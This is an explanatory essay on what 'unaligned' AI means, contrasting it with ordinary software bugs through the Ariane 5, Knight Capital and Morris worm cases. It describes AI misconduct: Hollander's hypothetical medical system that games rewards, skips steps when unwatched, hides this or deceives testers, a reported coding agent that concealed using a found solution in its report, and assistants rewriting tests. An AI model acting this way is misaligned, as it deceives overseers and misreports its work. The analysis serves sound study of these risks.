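# Unaligned AI and ordinary software: what "unaligned" means, and why some expect a planetary disaster

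## What "unaligned" means, and whether the word fits ordinary software

AI alignment is research on building artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose objectives match what people intend. Researchers use "unaligned" and "misaligned" interchangeably for a system whose objectives differ from those intentions. An objective here is the result a system's choices work toward, whether a person wrote it down or an automatic process produced it. A system can have an objective without having wishes or feelings.

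Some researchers expect unaligned AI to bring disaster to the whole planet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded more than 20 years ago, holds the strongest form of this view. Its main concern is superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. MIRI's *The Problem* says human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The institute's research leaders put the likelihood at more than 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

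Other people who take the risk seriously make weaker claims. In May 2023, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, which appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), gives no probability or date and does not mention alignment.

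The dispute reached a much wider public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then said he personally put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Franzen, a sceptic, reports that figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), but worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The phrase "unaligned AI" also appeared in opinion pieces that month, including Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026).

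The claim has three parts, each of which needs its own evidence: that AI may be unaligned, that the harm could be planetary, and that the harm is near. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it and the permanent loss at the end as distinct steps. They warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. Their account also gives "planetary" a usable meaning, which excludes even very bad disasters from which people recover. Humans would have to die out, or permanently lose either the capacity to restore a viable civilisation or any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes.

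MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out that AI will become more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if this were still two decades away.

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that aircraft crashes and computer network failures do not by themselves show that AI is an exceptional threat. If they did, a payroll program with an error would be a small example of what MIRI fears. Whether it is one depends on how people build such programs and on what "unaligned" means beyond the older term "bug".

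### How people make a program and how they make a model

A programmer makes a conventional program by writing rules. A payroll program might multiply each worker's hours by the hourly rate, and pay any hours above 40 at one and a half times that rate. The computer only carries out those rules, so if a pay slip is wrong, somebody can read the program and find the line at fault. Some impressive programs work this way, including Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played well because people had broken the game down into steps that a machine could carry out very quickly without understanding them.

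Most of today's leading AI systems are made differently from ordinary software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science guided by over 100 experts. Developers start with a neural network, a large web of connected processing nodes in which every connection has a numerical strength, or weight. They feed it examples, and when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. This repeated adjustment is called training. In the first stage, which takes weeks or months, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

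In a second stage, developers refine the model, often with reinforcement learning, which gives it positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. This process is designed to raise a number called the reward. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content. They can also give it tools, such as a web browser and a memory, to make it an agent, which is a system that can take a series of actions towards a goal.

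People write the training algorithm, select the data and set the rewards, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model picks one answer over another. MIRI says that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and quotes Hinton's comparison of the learning algorithm with the principle of evolution. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* argues that developers can specify what traditional software will do, but nobody can specify what the new AI systems will want or verify how they will act.

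Flaws in traditional software can go unnoticed for years too. Heartbleed sat for about two years in an encryption library that much of the internet relied on before anyone noticed it. Traditional software and trained models differ more reliably in how engineers repair them. Once engineers had found Heartbleed, they could identify the faulty lines and replace them. They usually repair a trained model by training it further, which can weaken something it learned earlier.

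### From a wish to a behaviour

AI systems and ordinary software both come about in steps. Someone wants something, someone writes a specification of what the system must do, and engineers build a system to meet it. The system then acts in the world. A fault can enter at any of these steps.

The firm in the payroll example wants to pay its staff correctly. Its specification defines hours worked as clock-out time minus clock-in time. On the autumn night when the clocks go back, a shift from ten in the evening to six in the morning lasts nine hours, but the program pays for eight. The program meets its specification exactly, yet underpays the staff because the specification doesn't match what the firm wants.

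A different fault occurs when the specification is correct but a programmer types 0.5 instead of 1.5 for the overtime rate. A program with no coding errors can also go wrong later, if the firm opens a branch in a country with a 35-hour week and runs the old program there, because conditions no longer match those the specification assumed. The same thing happened with the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

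Yoav Hollander, an engineer who co-originated a standard method for checking computer chips, thinks the dangerous faults are those in specifications. In a 2026 Foretellix post, *When is misalignment just a bug?*, he describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had specified that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe, because nobody had thought of it. In his experience, such omissions kill projects and people far more than coding errors do. No one can list them all in advance, though they are obvious afterwards.

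With a trained model the chain has an extra link, because somebody must turn the specification into a score. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as the number of approving clicks in place of the usefulness of answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a specification failure, people do not manage to state what they want. In a generalisation failure, they state it correctly, but the system learns something else that happened to earn the same score during training. MIRI considers the second problem more fundamental because, in its view, developers have no dependable way to give a system any particular goal, however well they word it.

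The chain may also repeat. Hollander imagines a laboratory that produces a general model, a company that turns it into a system for diagnosing patients, and a hospital that adapts the system to its own needs. Each step has its own specification, with its own gaps, and a hospital administrator may never see the laboratory's specification.

### What researchers mean by alignment

*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) defines the alignment problem in a common way, as how to build AI that tries to do what its designers want. Hollander gives a more demanding definition, under which an aligned system must reliably do what the people in charge of it actually intend, pursue that aim and not merely the metric it received, and respect the limits they set, in all the situations where they use it. The people in charge could be the designers, the company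 that operates the system or the person typing a request, and they may want different things. Calling a system unaligned is therefore incomplete without specifying whom it is unaligned with.

A wider definition measures a system against human values. Dung points out that a system faithfully aligned with malicious designers might be extremely harmful. By this definition, such a system is unaligned even though it does what its designers want. The wider definition is also vaguer. Großmann (2026) criticizes it for this in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that values vary between people, conflict within one person and change over time, and that AI systems may themselves help to change them. He cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things a system might be aligned with (instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values), and a system can satisfy one of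 these while failing another.

Writers also differ on whether the word describes a system's aims or its conduct. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several definitions. The philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply "misaligned" to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour arising specifically from problems with a system's objectives, which excludes the mistyped overtime rate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) requires that the system knowingly cause harm against its developer's intent, but it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias picked up in training.

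*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses a loose definition of misalignment. It examines 20,574 sessions between software developers and AI coding agents, and counts any visible breakdown that a developer had to correct, whether the agent failed to carry out an explicit instruction or misjudged what the developer meant. By this definition, an agent that is simply too weak for the job counts as misaligned.

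Experimenters have difficulty telling an unaligned system from a weak one. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI wanted a definition they could test on Codex, a model that completes computer code. They counted the model as misaligned with its user if it produced output B when the user would prefer output A, provided it was capable both of producing A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Hidden ability counted too, so the model was capable of producing A if a differently worded request or a little extra training brought A out.

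The researchers then wrote a subtly faulty solution to each of 30 programming problems. They asked Codex to solve 158 new problems, placing three worked examples, either correct or subtly faulty, before each one. Codex wrote worse code after faulty examples than after correct ones. Telling it to write correct code anyway helped only a little, and the gap was wider for larger versions of the model.

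Inability explains this poorly, since the same model did better when the surrounding code was better. It had learned to continue a text in the style in which it began, which is not what a programmer wants from an assistant. The researchers thought it unlikely that unusual input had confused the model, because the public code in its training data contains plenty of similar errors. Their case for the second condition relied partly on an assumption they did not demonstrate, that light training would teach Codex to recognise a request for correct code.

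### Bugs, capability failures and misalignment

An example shows how the three differ. Suppose the firm with the payroll program opens a help desk for questions about pay and wants every question answered correctly.

Its first help desk is a hand-written program that looks up overtime rates in a table. A programmer has pointed it to last year's table, so every answer about overtime is wrong until someone corrects that one line of code. This is a bug, a fault in a program or its specification that makes the program behave in a way its makers did not want.

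Next the firm installs a trained model. Some workers send photographs of handwritten timesheets, and the model misreads them. Neither rewording the question nor a small amount of extra training helps. This is a capability failure, because the system cannot do the task whatever its objective. Dung makes the same point with a crude chess program that plays to win, as its designer wanted, but is so bad at chess that it loses to mediocre players.

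Now suppose the model reads handwriting well, but its training rewarded it for every question it closed. When a worker disputes a pay slip, it sends a polite standard reply and closes the case. When asked to prepare the same case for an auditor, it works out the correct sum. The model can therefore produce the right answer and can tell when someone wants one. This meets both of OpenAI's conditions, so its failure is misalignment.

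A worker who receives one wrong answer cannot tell which of the three has occurred. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that much apparent incompetence may be misalignment, as when a coding assistant rewrites the tests instead of repairing the program. Repeated failures give a clue. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes failures that are consistently undesired, which look like misalignment, from failures that vary between attempts, which look more like industrial accidents. But consistency does not prove misalignment, because the help desk with last year's table errs in the same direction every time, so someone still has to check what the system can do under other conditions.

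The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line, not knowing that the line needs maintenance. They class this as a mistake rather than misalignment, and expect testing and other standard safety engineering to reduce such mistakes drastically, because no adversary is working against the engineers. They do not expect these methods to be as effective when a system knowingly acts against its developers.

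Hollander draws the boundary elsewhere. He holds that "bug" and "misalignment" overlap and that neither contains the other. He uses "bug" broadly, for any failure that engineers can find by testing and then fix, so that it takes in capability failures. A medical system that misses a rare disease on which nobody trained it has a bug and is not misaligned. At the other extreme, a system that deceives its testers is misaligned, and its failure is unlike a bug. Between these lie most of the failures that people now observe. He sets out six hypothetical cases of misalignment in a medical system:

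| Case | What the medical system does | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | Marks borderline symptoms as resolved, since this raises its reward and no requirement forbids it | Add the missing requirement |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Takes care when a doctor is watching and skips steps otherwise, since in training the doctors attended the severe cases | Try severe cases with no doctor present |
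| Motivated reasoning | Prescribes a needlessly expensive treatment that its reward favours, with a reasonable-looking justification | Little that is clear-cut, since it is uncertain what the system "knows" |
| Knowing reward-satisfaction | Breaks its own written rules openly for a high enough reward | Measure it, since nothing is hidden |
| Partial hiding | Skips steps and conceals this where it expects a check | Probe many unusual situations at random |
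| Strategic deception | Pursues an unintended objective over many episodes and adapts to the tests themselves | Look for early traces in older versions, and contain the system |

The first five fall within the overlap and the last does not. The list is a sketch, and Hollander calls his attempt to match it with real behaviour very tentative. He finds one real case close to partial hiding in Anthropic's published safety assessment of its model Fable 5. A coding agent used a finished solution it had found in a project's history, then gave the user a clean report that did not mention it. He found no proven case of strategic deception in the assessment, and he concedes that this kind may account for most of the risk. His argument suggests that ordinary engineering could address much of today's misalignment, but it leaves open whether the same is true of strategic deception, on which the prediction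 of disaster chiefly depends.

All these distinctions require knowing what people intended, and hindsight distorts our view of that. Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from a bad result, because intentions are invisible and, after a disaster, almost any consequence is easy to describe as unintended. An aligned system can do harm by accident or because of outside events, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He imagines an AI system that in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind most current AI models. By the standards of the time, the invention would have matched its makers' wishes. If Transformers later caused severe harm to society, anyone judging by results would call the system misaligned, though nothing about it had changed.

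His remedy comes from the law of negligence, which judges an act by what people could have known beforehand. Anyone who wants to show misalignment should first establish what was intended, using evidence that predates the outcome. This is often possible for ordinary projects, because contracts, requirements and instructions survive. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* applies a similar rule, recording misalignment only where a developer has expressed an instruction or intention. No comparable document exists for "human values", which is a good reason to prefer the narrower definitions when examining actual incidents.

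### Whether ordinary software is unaligned

*Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits “misalignment”* offers a useful test of whether ordinary software can be misaligned, using an invented incident report. A company's software steers drivers around collisions. One day there are seven collisions on a stretch of road, and several bugs interact so that each collision separately diverts 400 vehicles an hour onto the same county road, 2,800 an hour in all. The county road has no mobile phone reception, so the software does not detect the resulting jam and keeps sending cars.

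One may reply that "unaligned" does not apply to software, because a program has no objective of its own. This is convincing for the payroll program. Dung borrows a deliberately modest standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Such a system usually moves toward certain states from many starting points and returns to them when disturbed. A payroll program does not do this. If a bank transfer fails, it does not look for another way to pay the worker, and attributing goals to it adds nothing to what people can learn by reading its code.

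But whether a system has an objective does not depend on whether it was trained or written by hand. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which has no desires but finds another way to win when its plan is blocked. Deep Blue did the same, and people wrote its rules. The traffic software also has an objective in Dung's modest sense, because it compares routes and picks quick ones, and that objective was the one its makers wanted. The problems were how diverted cars were counted and the lack of data from the county road. "Misaligned" could in principle apply to such software, but it is the wrong word for this incident.

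Another reply applies the word to the program's makers instead of the program. Suppose the employer has the payroll program round every shift down to the nearest hour. The program does what the employer wants and underpays the staff. It is aligned with one party and not the other, and the real conflict is between people. This reply describes deliberate wrongdoing well, but it doesn't fit honest errors, since the people who forgot about the clocks going back wanted the same thing as the night shift. It also doesn't address the prediction of disaster, which concerns systems that pursue something their own makers did not intend.

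The last reply is that ordinary software is unaligned, but trivially and harmlessly so. Few large programs match their makers' intentions in every detail. Thorstad shows how little the word means when used this broadly. An AI system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would fear it. For the disaster to follow, he argues, the misalignment must be far more drastic. The system would have to treat the disempowerment of humanity as significantly less bad than it should, or value some other goal so highly that the goal outweighed it. A payroll program makes no such value judgments, so its defects are not a mild form of the misalignment Thorstad describes, and adding more defects would not bring it any closer.

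Software that is unaligned in a trivial sense can still do harm. The same arithmetic mistake that is a nuisance in a pay slip can kill a patient if it sets the dose of a drug. How much damage a fault does depends on what the software controls and whether anyone can intervene, and this is as true of a bug as of a misaligned agent.

The word "unaligned" therefore fits a program to the extent that the program selects among options in order to bring about some result, and only where that result differs from what the people concerned wanted. Most ordinary software fails the first condition. Much of the rest meets it and still fails for other reasons. Since the label does not settle how serious a failure was, five questions are worth asking about any case, from a conventional program to a group of AI agents:

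1. **What did people want?** The answer has to rest on what they intended before the event, for Großmann's reason, and it has to name the people.
2. **What did they write down?** This may be code, a list of requirements, an instruction in plain English or a scheme of rewards. Comparing it with the first answer exposes a fault in the specification.
3. **What did the system do?** Where its behaviour departs from the wish, the further point is whether it was able to do better.
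4. **How far and how fast did the harm spread?** Much depends here on scale, the number of people, machines or decisions that one system or its copies affect.
5. **Who could stop it?** Someone must notice the failure, have the means to intervene and still have time. Autonomy, meaning how much a system does and for how long without a person approving each step, reduces the chance that anyone will.

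## Ariane 5 (1996): a program that followed its specification

Ariane 5, the successor to Ariane 4, was a European rocket for putting satellites into orbit. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's report that July, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a single number too large for the space a program had reserved for it.

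The program came from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), Ariane 4 had 113 successful launches and three failures between 1988 and 2003. By 1996 the engineers had good reason to trust its software.

### The flight

Ariane 5 needed constant readings of its angle and motion to steer. An inertial reference system supplied them, using rotation and acceleration sensors and its own small computer. It sent the readings to the rocket's main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to hold the planned course. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside as a backup.

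Part of the units' software performed alignment, which in rocketry means levelling the instrument against gravity and finding north from the Earth's rotation while the rocket stands still on the launch pad. This is unrelated to AI alignment. After lift-off the results are meaningless, because the calculation treats the rocket's movement as sensor error. On Ariane 5 the alignment function still ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

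One figure the program calculated, the "horizontal bias", depended on the rocket's sideways speed. The program first stored this figure as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen binary digits have 2^16, or 65,536, possible combinations, so a 16-bit signed integer can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

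Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose, with invented figures, that the horizontal bias reached 8,000 on an Ariane 4 flight and rose in proportion to the speed. On Ariane 5 it would reach 40,000 and cause an overflow, meaning that the number is too large for its 16 bits, just as 12,000 is too large for a four-digit counter.

The overflow raised an exception, a signal that an operation has gone wrong. Programmers can add code that catches an exception and continues, perhaps with the largest value that fits, but this conversion had none. The backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, roughly 30 seconds after lift-off. About 0.05 seconds later, the same error in the same code shut down the active unit.

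As it failed, the active unit sent out a pattern of bits describing the fault. The main computer processed this diagnostic pattern as flight data, which indicated that the rocket had swung far off course. It turned the nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and at 39 seconds the force of the air began to tear it apart. The self-destruct system then destroyed the rocket, as designed.

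The rocket broke up little more than two seconds after the first shutdown, too soon for anyone to intervene. The alignment function was scheduled to switch itself off about ten seconds after the break-up.

The damage was limited to the rocket and its cargo. Debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. The computer scientist Gérard Le Lann estimates in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the failure cost about 1.9 billion French francs, then some $370 million, and delayed the programme by a year.

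### The decisions behind it

Nobody meant the computers to stop in mid-flight, but most of the steps that led there were choices, and people had reasons for them.

The oldest choice was to let the alignment function keep running after lift-off. Engineers had made that choice more than ten years earlier, for previous Ariane rockets, in case a countdown stopped in its last few seconds. A fresh alignment took 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close in that time, so they kept the function running long enough to allow a quick restart. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common, and the Board presumed this was because changing something that worked seemed unwise.

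The engineers had also checked every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion could overflow. But protecting a variable takes processing time, and the project's target was to use no more than 80% of the unit's computer capacity. They protected four of the seven and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each of the three either had a physical limit or a large margin of safety. They were right about the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, where it could not grow large enough to overflow in the first 40 seconds of flight. Lions reports that project partners at several contractual levels jointly decided which variables to protect. The source code contained no justification for the decision, and the volume of documents hid it from outside reviewers.

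The same partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody had written instructions to test the unit against that trajectory, and nobody did. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. Full flight simulations could also have exposed it, and the original plan was to include the real units in them. In 1992 the project switched to software stand-ins, partly because the test equipment could not reproduce the units' precision. The Board accepted the technical reasons but thought it risky to treat such a critical device as proven on the basis of its own tests or its use on Ariane 4.

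Finally, the specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the circumstances in memory and stopping the processor. This makes sense when a component breaks at random, because an identical backup can take over, but it doesn't help when the fault is in the design, because the backup has the same fault. The rule shut down both computers, although neither had anything physically wrong with it. The Board remarked that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it", and it would have preferred the units to keep sending their best estimate of the rocket's orientation.

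The trouble therefore began early in the chain from wish to behaviour. The partners wanted a rocket that would reach orbit, but they wrote requirements that a unit could meet in full while destroying the rocket.

### Whether the software was at fault

The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann, who worked at INRIA, France's national research institute for computer science, studied the same findings and disagreed. He thought the fault was in system engineering, the work of dividing a large problem into parts and telling the builders of each part what conditions it must handle. The maximum horizontal bias depends on how the rocket flies. A programmer cannot be expected to guess it, so whoever designs the whole system has to specify the range of possible values.

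He supports this with a thought experiment. Imagine that the engineers had built the conversion into a chip, with the same cramped space for the result. The rocket would have crashed in the same way, and the Board would have called it a hardware error. Nor would it have helped to prove mathematically that every module was correct, since such a proof checks a program against its specification and not against the wish behind it. (AI coding agents met the same limit in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), where encryption code passed every proof although its specification was wrong for the larger settings.)

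In a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann attributes the accident to a single cause, which is that nobody specified that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. Only an engineer who knew the new rocket could have specified this. The title refers to an imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that the reused software would have suited.

Much of this agrees with the Board's own findings, and the disagreement is partly about what to call them. Le Lann also had an interest in the answer, because he was promoting a proof-based system engineering method that his own research project had developed. The decision about the seven variables doesn't fit neatly under either label, because it concerned particular lines of code but rested on a belief about how a rocket would fly. Still, Le Lann's thought experiment is hard to rebut. Better programming,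 in the narrow sense of turning a specification into code more faithfully, would not have saved the flight.

Neither diagnosis makes the software unaligned. The main computer had the objective its makers wanted, to hold the planned course, but it steered by false data. The reference units were only following a fixed rule when they shut down.

### How far flawed requirements explain software accidents

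Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines Ariane 5 and four other spacecraft losses in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. She regards Ariane 5 as typical and argues that almost all software-related aerospace accidents come from flawed requirements. The software did what its designers intended, but that was unsafe for the system as a whole.

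NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a close parallel. Its software was meant to cut the engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. In the most likely reconstruction, the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

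Leveson also cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often where the written requirements differed from what the system needed, or where people misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system. Leveson went further in a February 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* She wrote that in 40 years she had seen hundreds of accidents involving software, but none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

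One of her five spacecraft cases does not fit this well. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant into a software file. Leveson blames the process that let the mistake through, and that process was no doubt bad, but most people would not call a mistyped constant a flawed requirement.

Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, object to the reasoning behind such claims. After an accident, people can always say that the right requirement would have prevented it, so the accident counts as a failure of requirements almost by definition. Großmann warns against the same hindsight in judging misalignment. Johnson and Holloway also show how much the statistics depend on the categories. One researcher traced 24% of more than 1,000 bug reports to requirements, whereas an earlier study of more than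 16,000 reports, with a much finer classification, found 8%. They also quote the British safety regulator, which reviewed failures in industrial control systems and attributed 40% to requirements and 11% to software bugs.

The same difficulty affects a more recent count by Prokop, a NASA engineer. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, mostly in aerospace. She writes that one could argue the software performed exactly as programmed in every one. In 40% of them, additional code for an unplanned situation could have averted the problem, and she classes only 16% as traditional programming errors. This broadly supports Leveson, but Prokop includes Ariane 5 in the 16%, while Le Lann absolves its programmers entirely.

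The percentages are therefore weak evidence, and "almost all" may be too strong. Ariane 5 still supports the more limited claim that a program can meet its specification exactly and be dangerous, because its safety depends on where people use it. Leveson points out that the reference software was perfectly safe on Ariane 4.

### Finding and repairing the fault

The investigators' great advantage was that people had written the code and other people could read it. Searchers recovered both reference units from the debris, and the shutdown rule had made each unit save the circumstances of its failure before stopping. The Board compared the data saved in memory with the code. Investigators then ran the software on the ground with the rocket's actual trajectory, and the same sequence of failures occurred. Lions considers the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt. The Board issued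 its report just over five weeks after starting work.

The inquiry identified the conversion that failed and traced it to the decision to leave three variables unprotected. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists repairs that match the causes: switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop shutting down the processor when it detects a fault, and test the inertial reference units' electronics with real trajectories. ESA also promised a critical review of all the other software on the rocket. Le Lann notes that switching off the alignment function might only require changing one setting from true to false.

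Restoring confidence in the rocket took longer than finding the fault. The second flight, in October 1997, followed almost 16 months of checks, according to CNES (2023), and left a satellite in a lower orbit than planned. A third flight a year later qualified the rocket for full operation. By the time Ariane 5 retired in July 2023, it had completed 112 fully successful missions in 117 flights, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ending an era, Europe launches its final Ariane 5 rocket*.

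Experts told Le Lann that they had found other errors in the code from the first flight, none of them fatal. Ariane 4 had flown successfully with those errors for more than ten years.

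## Knight Capital (2012) and the Morris worm (1988): ordinary software that acts fast or spreads

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, also kept old code that had done no harm for years. On 1 August 2012 that code cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Morris worm, a program that a student released in November 1988, reached somewhere between 1,000 and 6,000 computers within two days. Neither program was AI, but Knight's program traded without a person approving each order, and the worm spread without further help from its author. Ordinary software can therefore operate on a large scale and with a good deal of autonomy.

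### Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in shares listed in the United States. Its automatic router, SMARS, sent many of its orders to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router could split this "parent" order into ten "child" orders of 100 shares and send each one wherever shares were on offer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated the failure, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

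The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the count reached the total. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's sequence of operations. The change broke Power Peg, but Knight did not retest it. Without the count, Power Peg would buy the customer's 1,000 shares and then keep buying 100 more at a time, with no limit.

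This did not matter while nothing activated Power Peg. But in July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed it in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required it.

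On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades per customer order and roughly 1,500 trades a second. Soon afterwards George Michaels, a former bank technologist, guessed correctly that the program was failing to register completed orders. In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* he compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water long after there is enough.

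Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors overpaid and others got a bargain. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Knight's own shares lost 75% of their value in two days (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*), and a $400 million rescue gave outside investors most of the company.

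### Why it took 45 minutes to stop

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, some orders of the new type that were for early trading set off automatic emails, and 97 of these went to a group of staff before the open. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

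When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used partly for trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the router from sending orders. The monitoring screen raised no alarm and did not display the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

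Knight's delay in stopping its router puzzled some securities professionals, who told Financial Advisor that firms can typically disable a trading program instantly. The SEC's findings largely explain the delay. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely, and no guidance on when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and new orders began to activate it there too.

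Varma, a finance professor, thinks the regulator put too much weight on the events of 2012. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, he calls the untested 2005 change the biggest failure and the missed server perhaps the least serious. He also rejects the complaint that the router lacked its own controls against erroneous orders. He argues that other programs had already checked the orders, and that nobody expects every routine in a system to ask for the customer's password again.

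He is probably right about 2005, since a test then could have exposed the fault seven years before it did any damage. The password comparison is less convincing. One control the SEC had in mind would have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Checks further upstream could not have caught the error, because the customers' orders were correct and the error arose inside the router.

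Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty over the events of August 2012. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

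### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm onto the Internet on 2 November 1988. The Internet was then mainly a research network of about 60,000 computers.

Accounts of what Morris wanted differ. He told the jury at his trial that he had hoped to write a program that "would spread as widely as possible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Student Tells How 'Worm' Went Wild* (1990). The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld his conviction, described his goal as demonstrating the inadequacy of network security. A Cornell commission, to which Morris declined to speak, suspected that he might have had no definite purpose. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, quotes the commission's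 phrase "unfocused intellectual meandering".

These accounts all date from after the event, when Morris had good reason to present himself as harmless. The code is better evidence of whether he meant harm, because he wrote it beforehand. Eichin and Rochlis, two programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), were on one of the teams that took the worm apart. In *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), they found that it did not destroy data or attempt to.

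Morris also wanted the worm to go unnoticed, which meant keeping it to one copy per computer. He had it check whether a computer already held a copy, and copy itself only if there was none. But administrators could block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so Morris made it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. The appeals court found that he had underestimated how many times each computer would be checked.

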